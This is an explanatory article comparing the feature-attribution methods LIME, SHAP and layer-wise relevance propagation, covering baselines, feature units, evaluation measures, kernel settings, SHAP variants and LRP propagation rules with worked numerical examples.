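# LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation compared on the same tasks, and whether their explanations can be combined

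## What attribution scores are and how two methods can be compared

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes many input features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a medical record, and returns a number. For a classifier, the number to explain is usually the score of one class before the softmax, the final step that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature. Each score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

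LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are three widely used ways to get such a list. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. SHAP divides the credit for the output among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. LRP passes the output back through a neural network layer by layer, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input.

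Two attribution methods can give contradictory scores for the same prediction. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, trained a neural network to predict diabetes and explained one positive prediction with four methods. SHAP gave the patient's body mass index a negative score, as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, gave it a positive score. Readers can't tell from the two methods' charts alone which score is wrong, if either is, because that depends on settings the charts leave out.

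### Baselines, masks and feature units

To score how much a feature contributes to the output, a method needs some way to represent the same input without that feature. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so another value has to take its place. The baseline is the input, or set of inputs, that represents a feature being absent. For photographs it may be a black image, a blurred copy or the average training image, and for tables it is often a sample of rows from the training data. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small test models with known answers, uses zero by default because people typically consider it neutral. In a photograph, though, zero is black, which can also be the actual color of an object.

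A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to replace by the baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used masks to write several attribution methods in one form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 otherwise, φᵢ is that feature's score, and φ₀ is the model's output at the baseline. The sum g(z) approximates the model's output on the masked input. If g(z) equals the model's output when the mask keeps every feature, the scores sum to that output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. Completeness does not determine how that total is divided among the features.

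*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a small example to show how scores depend on the baseline. The model multiplies two numbers, f = x₁x₂, and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. From the baseline (0, 0), both numbers rise together. The effect of x₁ at each point equals the current value of x₂, and vice versa. Both values average ½ along the line, so the scores are (½, ½). From the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so the scores are (0, 1). Both sets of scores are complete and correct, but the first divides the credit for raising both features from 0, while the second gives the credit for adding x₂ when x₁ is already there.

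People also choose the feature unit before any method runs. In text it may be a word or part of a word. In an image it may be a pixel, a square patch or a superpixel, which is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels treated as one feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places superpixels between raw pixels and whole objects.

Six other methods turn up again and again beside LIME, SHAP and LRP:

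- The gradient scores a feature by how fast the output changes when the feature changes by a tiny amount.
- Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from baseline to input, then multiplies by the distance the feature travelled.
- DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back to the input.
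- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a convolutional layer, normally the last one, and weights them by their gradients to produce a coarse heatmap.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records how much the output changes.

Some attribution methods measure quite different things. Sarpong and Commey consider the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out. Between x = 0 and x = 1 it rises by 0.993, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of that increase to x. The gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, because the function is nearly flat there.

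### How researchers grade an attribution

Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model's output depends on. Robustness is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. It can be measured by searching all inputs within a small distance of the original for the largest change in the scores. Localization is how much of the score falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness. If a classifier recognises trains by the rails, a faithful heatmap that highlights the rails will localize worse than an unfaithful one that highlights the locomotive.

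A removal test is meant to measure faithfulness directly. The experimenter deletes features from the input in order of score, highest first, and records how the output changes. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. In the insertion version, the experimenter starts from a baseline image and adds features in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. Both versions need something to stand in for the missing features, so the test results also depend on the choice of baseline.

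The alternative is to compare each explanation with a ground truth, a correct explanation known from how the data or the model was built. For a linear model, researchers have often used the coefficients as the ground truth. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every input, although the explanations are supposed to be about individual inputs. They also object to measures that compare only the order of the features, because such a measure gives an explanation the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

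Many faithfulness measures perturb the input and check whether the attribution scores predict the change in the output. Rawal and colleagues show that one can derive the attribution that gets the best possible result on a measure of this kind. Depending on the choice of perturbations, that attribution can be LIME's or SHAP's. If either method does best in a comparison that uses such a measure, the reason may therefore be that the method and the measure share an assumption.

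Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the features. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n features without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's two ranks. Because it only compares the methods with each other, the correlation can be high even when both are wrong.

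### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Sarpong and Commey propose a strict rule that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same baseline, definition of an absent feature, path and perturbations. Taken literally, this rules out almost any comparison of LIME with LRP, because LRP does not perturb anything. A more workable rule is to match whatever the researcher can set for both methods and treat any remaining differences as properties of the methods. The five things to match are then the model, the output explained, the feature unit, the baseline, and the amount of computing and tuning allowed.

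Attribution scores depend on whether the method explains a class's score before the softmax or its probability after it. A feature that only lowers another class's score raises the explained class's probability without changing its score.

Two methods compared on the same model should also explain the same part of it. Grad-CAM usually starts at the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the layers after it, which is easier than explaining the whole network. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tiled four photographs into a grid and measured how much of the positive score fell on the photograph of the class being explained. Integrated Gradients scattered its score almost regardless of which photograph showed that class when applied at the input pixels, but it localized about as well as Grad-CAM when applied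 at the last convolutional layer.

Budget has two parts, computation and tuning. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP estimate their scores from a random set of masks, and with too few masks a second run gives a different list. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking each method against a run with a larger budget before reporting that methods disagree. Tuning is harder to equalize. LRP has a choice of rules for each layer, and Rao and colleagues found that changing one number in one rule improved its localization from poor to very good. LIME on images also has an easily overlooked setting, the algorithm that divides the picture into superpixels. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four such algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME marked as relevant varied strongly. Quick-Shift, LIME's default,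 matched the human reference worst. If a study tunes LRP carefully but runs LIME with its default settings, part of the difference it finds is due to unequal tuning.

Two methods' scores can differ only because the methods use different feature units. Suppose a class score of 9 is the sum of the contributions of six pixels. Pixels a₁ to a₃ form superpixel A, and b₁ to b₃ form superpixel B.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
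|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel method | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Superpixel method, copied to pixels | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The pixel method returns each pixel's exact contribution, and the superpixel method returns the exact totals, 6 for A and 3 for B. To compare them, a researcher copies each superpixel's score to every pixel inside it, a conversion that *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes for LIME. The rank correlation over the six pixels is then −0.32 (tied pixels share their average rank), so the methods appear to disagree. If the researcher instead sums the pixel method's scores within each superpixel, the results are 6 and 3, the same as the superpixel method's scores.

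Real heatmaps show the same contrast in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), where maps from LRP and the gradient look scattered, while maps from LIME and a sampling version of SHAP look like blocks because both work on superpixels. Converting fine scores to coarse ones is safer than the reverse. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (2021) does this by averaging pixel scores over each patch before the comparison. Averaging and summing can rank patches differently when the patches differ in size. For example, a hundred pixels at 0.1 each have a larger sum than five pixels at 1 each, but a smaller average.

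When features interact, the sum of their scores only approximates the score they would get as a single feature. For example, suppose a model multiplies three numbers, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. Each number has a Shapley value of ⅓, so the first two add up to ⅔. If those two were a single feature, its Shapley value would be ½.

Much of the disagreement between two methods can come from a difference in coarseness. Rao and colleagues correlated the localization scores of pixel-level Integrated Gradients with those of Grad-CAM, image by image, on the network VGG19. The rank correlation was 0.3, and blurring the Integrated Gradients maps raised it to 0.78. Coarseness does not explain all of the disagreement, however. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) converted the maps of several methods to the same superpixels, and they still differed visibly.

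### Redundant and complementary methods

If two methods still differ after this matching, whether it is worth running both depends on a measure of quality chosen in advance, such as a removal test, agreement with ground truth or the accuracy of people who use the explanation. The methods are redundant if the worse one by that measure adds nothing measurable to the better one. They are complementary if using both beats the better one alone, or if one can answer a question that the other cannot. Beating the average of the two is not enough, because a combination can easily do that and still be worse than the better method.

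*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) gives a way to combine attributions that makes the definition testable. It uses a weighted average, with non-negative weights that sum to one and are chosen to improve robustness and faithfulness. Because one option is to give A all the weight, the best weights can't do worse than A on the measure and inputs used to select them. A gain is therefore evidence only if it appears on new inputs or on a separate measure.

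*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) defines complementarity in terms of information instead. A second explanation adds the information it contains minus the part it shares with the first. The paper recommends a small overlap, but not zero, so that a reader can connect the two. Its examples mostly pair different kinds of explanation, such as an attribution and a statement of what would have to change to flip the decision. The definition is too permissive for two attributions of the same prediction, because the paper suggests measuring information by properties such as an explanation's length and number of features, and a list of random numbers would count as having as much information as a correct attribution.

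Two methods can have low correlation without being complementary, because one of them may be noise. Suppose the correct scores of four features are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Method A finds them, and method B returns the same numbers shuffled at random as 2, 4, 1 and 3. The rank correlation between A and B is 0. Averaging them gives 3, 3.5, 1.5 and 2, which wrongly ranks the second feature first and lowers the rank correlation with the correct scores from 1 for A alone to 0.6.

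Nor can a respectable derivation rule out that a method is the noisy one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that complete and linear methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among them, can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. (Linear here means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.)

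Two methods can also have low correlation when both are correct. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis, argues that one prediction sometimes has several correct explanations and that two common classes of method aim at different ones. For example, the two baselines for the product x₁x₂ give the scores (½, ½) and (0, 1). Both are correct, so a person who wants both explanations needs both sets of scores.

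A low correlation could mean that the scores are noisy, that the two methods measure different things, or that they make errors that might cancel in an average. A high correlation is more informative, because if two methods rank the features in nearly the same order on nearly every input, the second adds little to any measure that depends only on that order.

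## How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

LIME and SHAP both compute scores by running the model on masked inputs. They differ mainly in how much weight each mask gets and in whether the scores have to add up to the output. Each name covers more than one procedure, since LIME's public code differs from the paper that introduced it and at least four algorithms are called SHAP.

### LIME step by step

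Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Model-agnostic means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. To explain one prediction, LIME does the following:

1. It divides the input into units that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels.
2. It draws random masks over those units and builds the masked inputs.
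3. It runs the model on each masked input and records the output, normally the probability of one class.
4. It gives each masked input a weight, which is larger the closer that input is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the masks. The coefficients of this linear model are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

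The sum runs over the sampled masks z, and f(z) is the model's output on the input masked by z. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the original and σ is the kernel width. The last term, Ω, is a penalty that keeps g simple. In the 2016 paper, it allows at most K features with nonzero scores. LIME picks those K features with the Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their scores by ordinary least squares.

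Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. The words LIME ranked highest for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Masking can only show how a model's output changes when units of the input are hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No choice of superpixels can explain that model's predictions, because every superpixel has the sepia tone.

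*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how LIME's public code for images differs from the LIME paper at nearly every step. In the LIME paper, the method first draws the number of units to keep, with every number equally likely, while the code keeps each superpixel with probability ½. The method in the paper greys out hidden superpixels, while the code fills each one with its own average color. The code also replaces the limit of K features with a ridge penalty on the sum of squared coefficients, which shrinks them all without setting any to zero. It draws 1,000 masks by default.

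### What LIME's settings change

LIME's kernel width is meant to make the explanation local, but the default image code samples few masks close to the original image. The code measures closeness by the cosine distance between masks, which is 1 − √s when a mask keeps a share s of the superpixels, and computes the weight as exp(−D²/(2 · 0.25²)). Each superpixel stays with probability ½, so in an image with 72 superpixels, about 95% of the masks hide between 28 and 44 of them and have weights between 0.68 and 0.32. A run of 1,000 masks will almost never include one that hides fewer than a quarter of the superpixels. A smaller width only shifts weight onto the few sampled masks that hide least, which leaves fewer useful samples.

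Default image LIME therefore describes how the model behaves on half-hidden images. For a very wide kernel and many samples, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives a superpixel's score as the average output over masks that keep it minus the average output over masks that hide it. If hiding half the image already destroys the prediction, these averages are almost equal. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that the regression then fits nearly constant values and the explanation loses its meaning.

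For tables, LIME also cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each column and then draws a value from that bin. The regression uses only whether each value fell in the same bin as the original. A score therefore describes the effect of a condition such as "glucose is between 120 and 140", compared with being in one of the other three bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, with enough samples, the scores depend only on which bins the input falls in. Small changes to the input usually leave the explanation unchanged, but a change that crosses a bin boundary can alter it completely.

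Changing the kernel width can reduce an important feature's score to zero. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) tested a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME on the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignored. The ignored features correctly got scores near zero, but x₁ got about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size. When the width was reduced from 1 to 0.53, the score of x₂ became zero.

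This follows from their formula. For a linear model, it takes the feature's weighted average inside the bin minus its weighted average outside, and multiplies the result by the model's coefficient. If the bin runs from 4 to 6 and both averages are 5, the score is zero, however large the coefficient. Changing the kernel width shifts both averages, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* finds widths at which a score is zero even with the default weights.

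Very small widths fail more obviously. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data, with the bins switched off. At a width of 0.1, every score was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the unaltered input, and a regression can't estimate the features' effects from a single point. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

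Two runs of LIME can differ because the masks are random. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that on tables, drawing a value inside each bin adds more randomness. Theory offers little guidance on how many samples are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that image LIME's scores converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows. The number they proved sufficient scales with the seventh power of the number of superpixels times e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Real runs converge with far fewer masks than this upper bound.

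LIME's scores may still need too many masks to settle. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 top-scoring superpixels from each run. With over 2,000 masks, the paper reports a Jaccard index (overlap divided by union) of about 0.4, which means two runs shared about 11 of the 20. Two random choices of 20 out of 60 superpixels would share about 7.

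Tan and colleagues argue that tiny weights let the penalty overwhelm the data and push the scores toward zero. In their formula, which measures distance by counting hidden superpixels, a mask that hides half of 20 superpixels has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui give as the default, the same mask has a weight of 0.5, which is too large for this argument to hold. Tan and colleagues propose building the weights into the sampling, and they report stable scores from 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25. Taken literally, though, their formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of about 0.9999999 at that width, so the samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original image. Scores from such samples would be stable but would give no information about the model.

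With 1,000 masks and about 100 superpixels, the squared errors far outweigh the default ridge penalty, so Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis. The penalty matters more with few samples or a narrow kernel. The limit of K features affects comparisons more than the penalty does, because it gives every feature outside the top K a score of zero. A rank correlation with another method then depends heavily on how the researcher treats ties.

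The choice of superpixels determines what LIME can give credit to. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a model that returns 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a score of 1. If the shape extends over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. With four superpixels, the scores are about ⅛ each and add up to about ½, though the model's output rises by 1. The scores also depend on how LIME fills in the superpixels it removes. A superpixel of uniform color looks the same after LIME replaces it with its average color, so it gets a score near zero even if the model depends on it.

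Noise and partly covered objects disturb the segmentation and therefore the regions that LIME highlights, according to *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw superpixels by hand. There may be no single best segmentation algorithm. Schallner and colleagues got their best results from an algorithm that makes small, even superpixels, but they expected it to do worse where large, uneven regions matter.

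### The Shapley value

SHAP's rule for sharing credit, the Shapley value, needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the features in S. The first is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in output when the feature joins, taken over every possible order.

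*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* gives a two-feature example that is easy to work out by hand. A patient has both a fever and a cough. The sickness score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with only one, and 2 with both.

- If fever comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, a change of +5. Cough then lowers it from 5 to 2, a change of −3.
- If cough comes first, cough gets +5 and fever gets −3.

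Each symptom's Shapley value is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The two values sum to 2, which is the patient's score minus the score with no symptoms.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods of the additive form given in the previous section, only the Shapley value has all three of the following properties. The scores satisfy completeness, which they call local accuracy. A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall, which they call consistency. Game theory textbooks usually start from a different list of properties: completeness, equal scores for features that always contribute equally, zero for a feature that never changes the output, and linearity.

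The proof shows that the scores are unique for a given v. It doesn't determine which v to use, and most models have no defined output when half their inputs are missing.

### Marginal and conditional expectations

There are two common ways to define v(S). The marginal version keeps the features in S at their actual values, fills in the others from random rows of data, and averages the model's output. The conditional version does the same but fills in the others only from cases that match the actual values of the features in S. Sarpong and Commey note that the choice matters whenever the features depend on each other.

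A model that ignores one of its inputs shows how large the difference can be. Suppose f = x₁, so x₂ plays no part. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is ρ, and the input is (1, 1). Either way, the value is 0 when no feature is known and 1 when x₁ is known. The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known:

| | v when only x₂ is known | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
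|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | ρ | 1 − ρ/2 | ρ/2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The unused feature gets 40% of the credit because it helps predict the feature that the model does use. Someone who wants to know whether a loan model uses the applicant's postcode should use the marginal version, which gives an unused postcode a score of zero. There is a reason to prefer the conditional version if the question is whether the model's decisions track postcode, either directly or through other features.

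The marginal version runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as an adult's height with an infant's weight, and the model's output on such inputs may be arbitrary. The conditional version avoids these inputs, but it requires estimating how every set of features depends on every other, which is hard with more than a few features.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, then assume that the features are independent to make the computation feasible. Under that assumption, the conditional and marginal versions are the same. On real data with correlated features, the algorithm computes the marginal version rather than the conditional one in the definition. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) also assumes independence, for KernelSHAP and for its own method. LIME's image code is also closer to the marginal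 version, since it fills a hidden superpixel the same way regardless of what the rest of the picture shows.

Replacing the missing features with one fixed baseline, such as their averages, takes less computation than averaging the output over many rows. For a linear model with independent features, using the averages does not change the scores, and the score of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between xᵢ and its average. For other models, it can change the scores.

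### KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME

Computing Shapley values from the definition takes 2ⁿ values of v, about 10¹⁸ for 60 superpixels. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression gives the same answer if it uses squared error, no penalty and the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where k is the number of features that the mask keeps and C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k. They called this method KernelSHAP. For k = 0 and k = n the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice the software turns these two cases into constraints: the linear model must match the baseline output exactly when the mask hides everything, and the real output exactly when it hides nothing. Together, the constraints guarantee completeness.

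The kernel differs sharply from LIME's. With ten features, the weights of single masks are:

| Features kept | LIME (default image kernel) | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.1 |

LIME gives the least weight to a mask that keeps a single feature, because the result differs most from the original. KernelSHAP gives that mask as much weight as one that hides a single feature and, when there are ten features, 70 times as much as one that keeps half. It favors these two kinds of mask because they show most directly what one feature does, either alone or when added to all the others.

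This changes the scores in the previous section's example, the product of three numbers with an input of all ones and a baseline of zero. KernelSHAP gives each number its Shapley value of ⅓, so the scores sum to the output of 1. LIME with a very wide kernel and no penalty gives each number ¼, for a total of ¾, because the output averages ¼ over the masks that keep a given number and 0 over the masks that hide it.

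On images and text, a researcher can turn LIME into KernelSHAP by changing the kernel and dropping the penalty, as long as both methods use the same units and fill hidden ones in the same way. On tables, the researcher also has to remove LIME's bins because, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, KernelSHAP doesn't use them.

KernelSHAP is exact only if the regression uses every mask. With more than about 20 features it has to use a sample of them, although the constraints still make each run's scores add up. The regression can also include a penalty again when it uses a sample. Lundberg and Lee used a form of Lasso when they tested how quickly KernelSHAP's estimates settle, because a penalty reduces the noise when there are few samples.

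### Four algorithms called SHAP

According to *midr* (2025), the best-known implementation of SHAP is the Python library shap. It contains several algorithms, so benchmark results reported for "SHAP" may come from any of them.

**TreeSHAP** uses the structure of a decision tree, or of an ensemble of trees such as a random forest, to compute exact Shapley values without listing every set of features. One version fills in missing features from a set of baseline rows, which gives the marginal value function. The other needs no baseline rows. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way, which roughly approximates the conditional value function. Each version is exact for its own value function, so the two can give different scores for the same tree.

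**DeepSHAP** adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. It treats the network as a chain of simple parts, such as linear layers and activation functions, whose Shapley values have known formulas. For each part, it divides each input's Shapley value by that input's difference from its baseline to get a multiplier. It then multiplies these multipliers backward through the network, as the chain rule does with derivatives, and multiplies the result for each feature by that feature's difference from its baseline. The scores satisfy completeness but are not exact Shapley values, because the values for a whole network do not generally follow from the values for its parts.

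**GradientSHAP**, also called Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. It draws a row from the training data and a random point on the line between that row and the input, computes the gradient at that point, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the row. The score is the average over many draws. Even with unlimited draws, the score doesn't always equal the Shapley value. For f = x₁²x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, while Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓.

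| | What it needs from the model | Cost of one explanation | Exact Shapley values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | outputs only | one model run per mask and baseline row | only with all 2ⁿ masks |
| TreeSHAP | the splits and leaves of the trees | without baseline rows, grows with trees × leaves × depth² | yes, for the chosen value function |
| DeepSHAP | the layers and activations of a network | about one forward and one backward pass per baseline row | no, except in special cases |
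| GradientSHAP | gradients | one gradient per draw | no, except in special cases |

To explain one prediction, KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks and 100 baseline rows runs the model 200,000 times, while default image LIME runs it 1,000 times. DeepSHAP with the same 100 rows needs about 100 forward and backward passes. Studies that explain thousands of images pixel by pixel therefore have good reason to use DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP. Readers can learn little from their results about KernelSHAP on superpixels, even if tables label both "SHAP".

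### What the scores mean

Both methods return signed scores in the units of the output they explain. For LIME, that output is usually a probability. KernelSHAP explains any number the user's function returns, while TreeSHAP on a gradient-boosted classifier often explains the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A LIME score of 0.2 and a TreeSHAP score of 0.2 for the same feature can therefore describe effects of different sizes, and this difference in units alone may lead the two methods to rank the features differently.

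KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP guarantee completeness, and GradientSHAP approaches it as the number of draws grows. LIME has no such guarantee. Suppose LIME explains the sickness score with no penalty and equal weights on all four combinations of symptoms. The best linear fit is 2 + 1 · fever + 1 · cough. Each symptom gets a score of 1, the same as its Shapley value, but the fitted model predicts 4 for a patient whose actual score is 2. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that tabular LIME generally has this kind of error, even when the model being explained is linear.

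LIME and SHAP score different units by default. LIME scores words, superpixels or bins. SHAP scores whatever units the user defines, which are normally whole columns in a table and may be single pixels or superpixels in an image. LIME's standard image display highlights only the superpixels with the highest positive scores, usually five. A study that compares this display with a full SHAP heatmap therefore leaves out all of LIME's negative scores and most of its positive ones.

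## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes its scores

LRP computes its scores from a trained network's weights and its activations on one input, so it needs no masked copies of the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy. The main constraint, conservation, is that the relevance in each layer must add up to the output being explained.

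### The basic rule

To explain one prediction, LRP does the following:

1. It runs the network once and keeps every neuron's activation.
2. It sets the relevance of the output neuron to the score of the chosen class, usually before the softmax.
3. It divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed.
4. It adds up what each lower neuron receives from all the neurons it feeds, and repeats step 3 one layer down until it reaches the input.

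In symbols, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight from i to j, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to neuron j, and R is relevance.

A small example network has three inputs, two hidden neurons P and Q, and an output that adds P and Q. The inputs contribute 6, 2 and −6 to P, and 1, 0 and 2 to Q, so P is 2, Q is 3 and the output is 5. The output passes relevance 2 to P and 3 to Q. P then passes 6, 2 and −6 to the inputs, and Q passes 1, 0 and 2. Adding these for each input gives final scores of 7, 2 and −4, which add up to the output of 5.

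Conservation does not guarantee sensible scores. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that ignores the signs of the contributions. It would divide P's relevance of 2 into 0.86, 0.29 and 0.86. The sum is right, but the third input, which lowers P, gets the same positive score as the first, which raises it.

### Rules for noise and negative evidence

The basic rule becomes unstable when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 6, 2 and −7.9, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 60, 20 and −79. Deep networks have a related problem called gradient shattering, where the gradient varies almost like noise between nearby inputs. The basic rule's scores are noisy too, because in networks of ReLU units (which output zero when their total is negative) they equal the gradient times the input.

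Four other rules change how a neuron divides its relevance:

- The **epsilon rule** adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ. This shrinks the relevance that passes through weakly activated neurons.
- The **gamma rule** multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before computing the shares, which favors positive evidence without discarding the negative.
- The **alpha-beta rule** divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. It multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts the negative shares multiplied by β, with α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues write the same condition as α + β = 1, with a negative β.)
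- The **z-plus rule** is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It ignores negative contributions entirely. The gamma rule approaches it as γ grows, and another published method, Excitation Backprop, is the same rule under a different name.

The rules divide P's relevance of 2 as follows:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
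| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 | −4.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Changing the rule can change the sign of a final score. With z-plus, the third input gets nothing from P and still gets 2 from Q, so its score is 2 instead of −4. A reader would conclude from the first heatmap that this input counts against the class, but from the second that it counts in favor.

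The z-plus rule also keeps every score between 0 and 1 if the output starts with a relevance of 1, however large the network's weights are, as Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) proved in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. With β = 1, their bound on the total positive relevance still doesn't depend on the weights, but it quadruples with each layer. The corresponding bound for the gradient grows with the size of the weights.

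### Where relevance gets lost

A neuron's bias, the constant added to its inputs' contributions, also receives a share of the relevance. Suppose P has a bias of 2, so that its total and its relevance are both 4. Its inputs still get 6, 2 and −6, which sum to 2, and the other 2 goes to the bias. If the bias is −1 instead, P has a relevance of 1, but its inputs still get a total of 2. In general, the inputs of neuron j get a total of Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), where zⱼ now includes the bias bⱼ. If an exact sum is needed, Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs, although this credits the inputs with a constant that none of them produced.

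The epsilon rule is designed to lose some relevance. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with a total of 2 loses 20% of its relevance, and one with a total of 0.1 loses 83%. The alpha-beta rule can wrongly add relevance. With α = 2, Q passes on 6 instead of 3 because it has no negative contributions to subtract.

Sarpong and Commey write that LRP satisfies conservation by construction and therefore satisfies completeness. Conservation holds only if biases and stabilizers absorb no relevance. Even then, LRP's scores add up to the output itself, while completeness requires them to add up to the output minus the output at a baseline. With a baseline of zero, these totals are equal for a ReLU network without biases, because such a network outputs zero when its input is zero.

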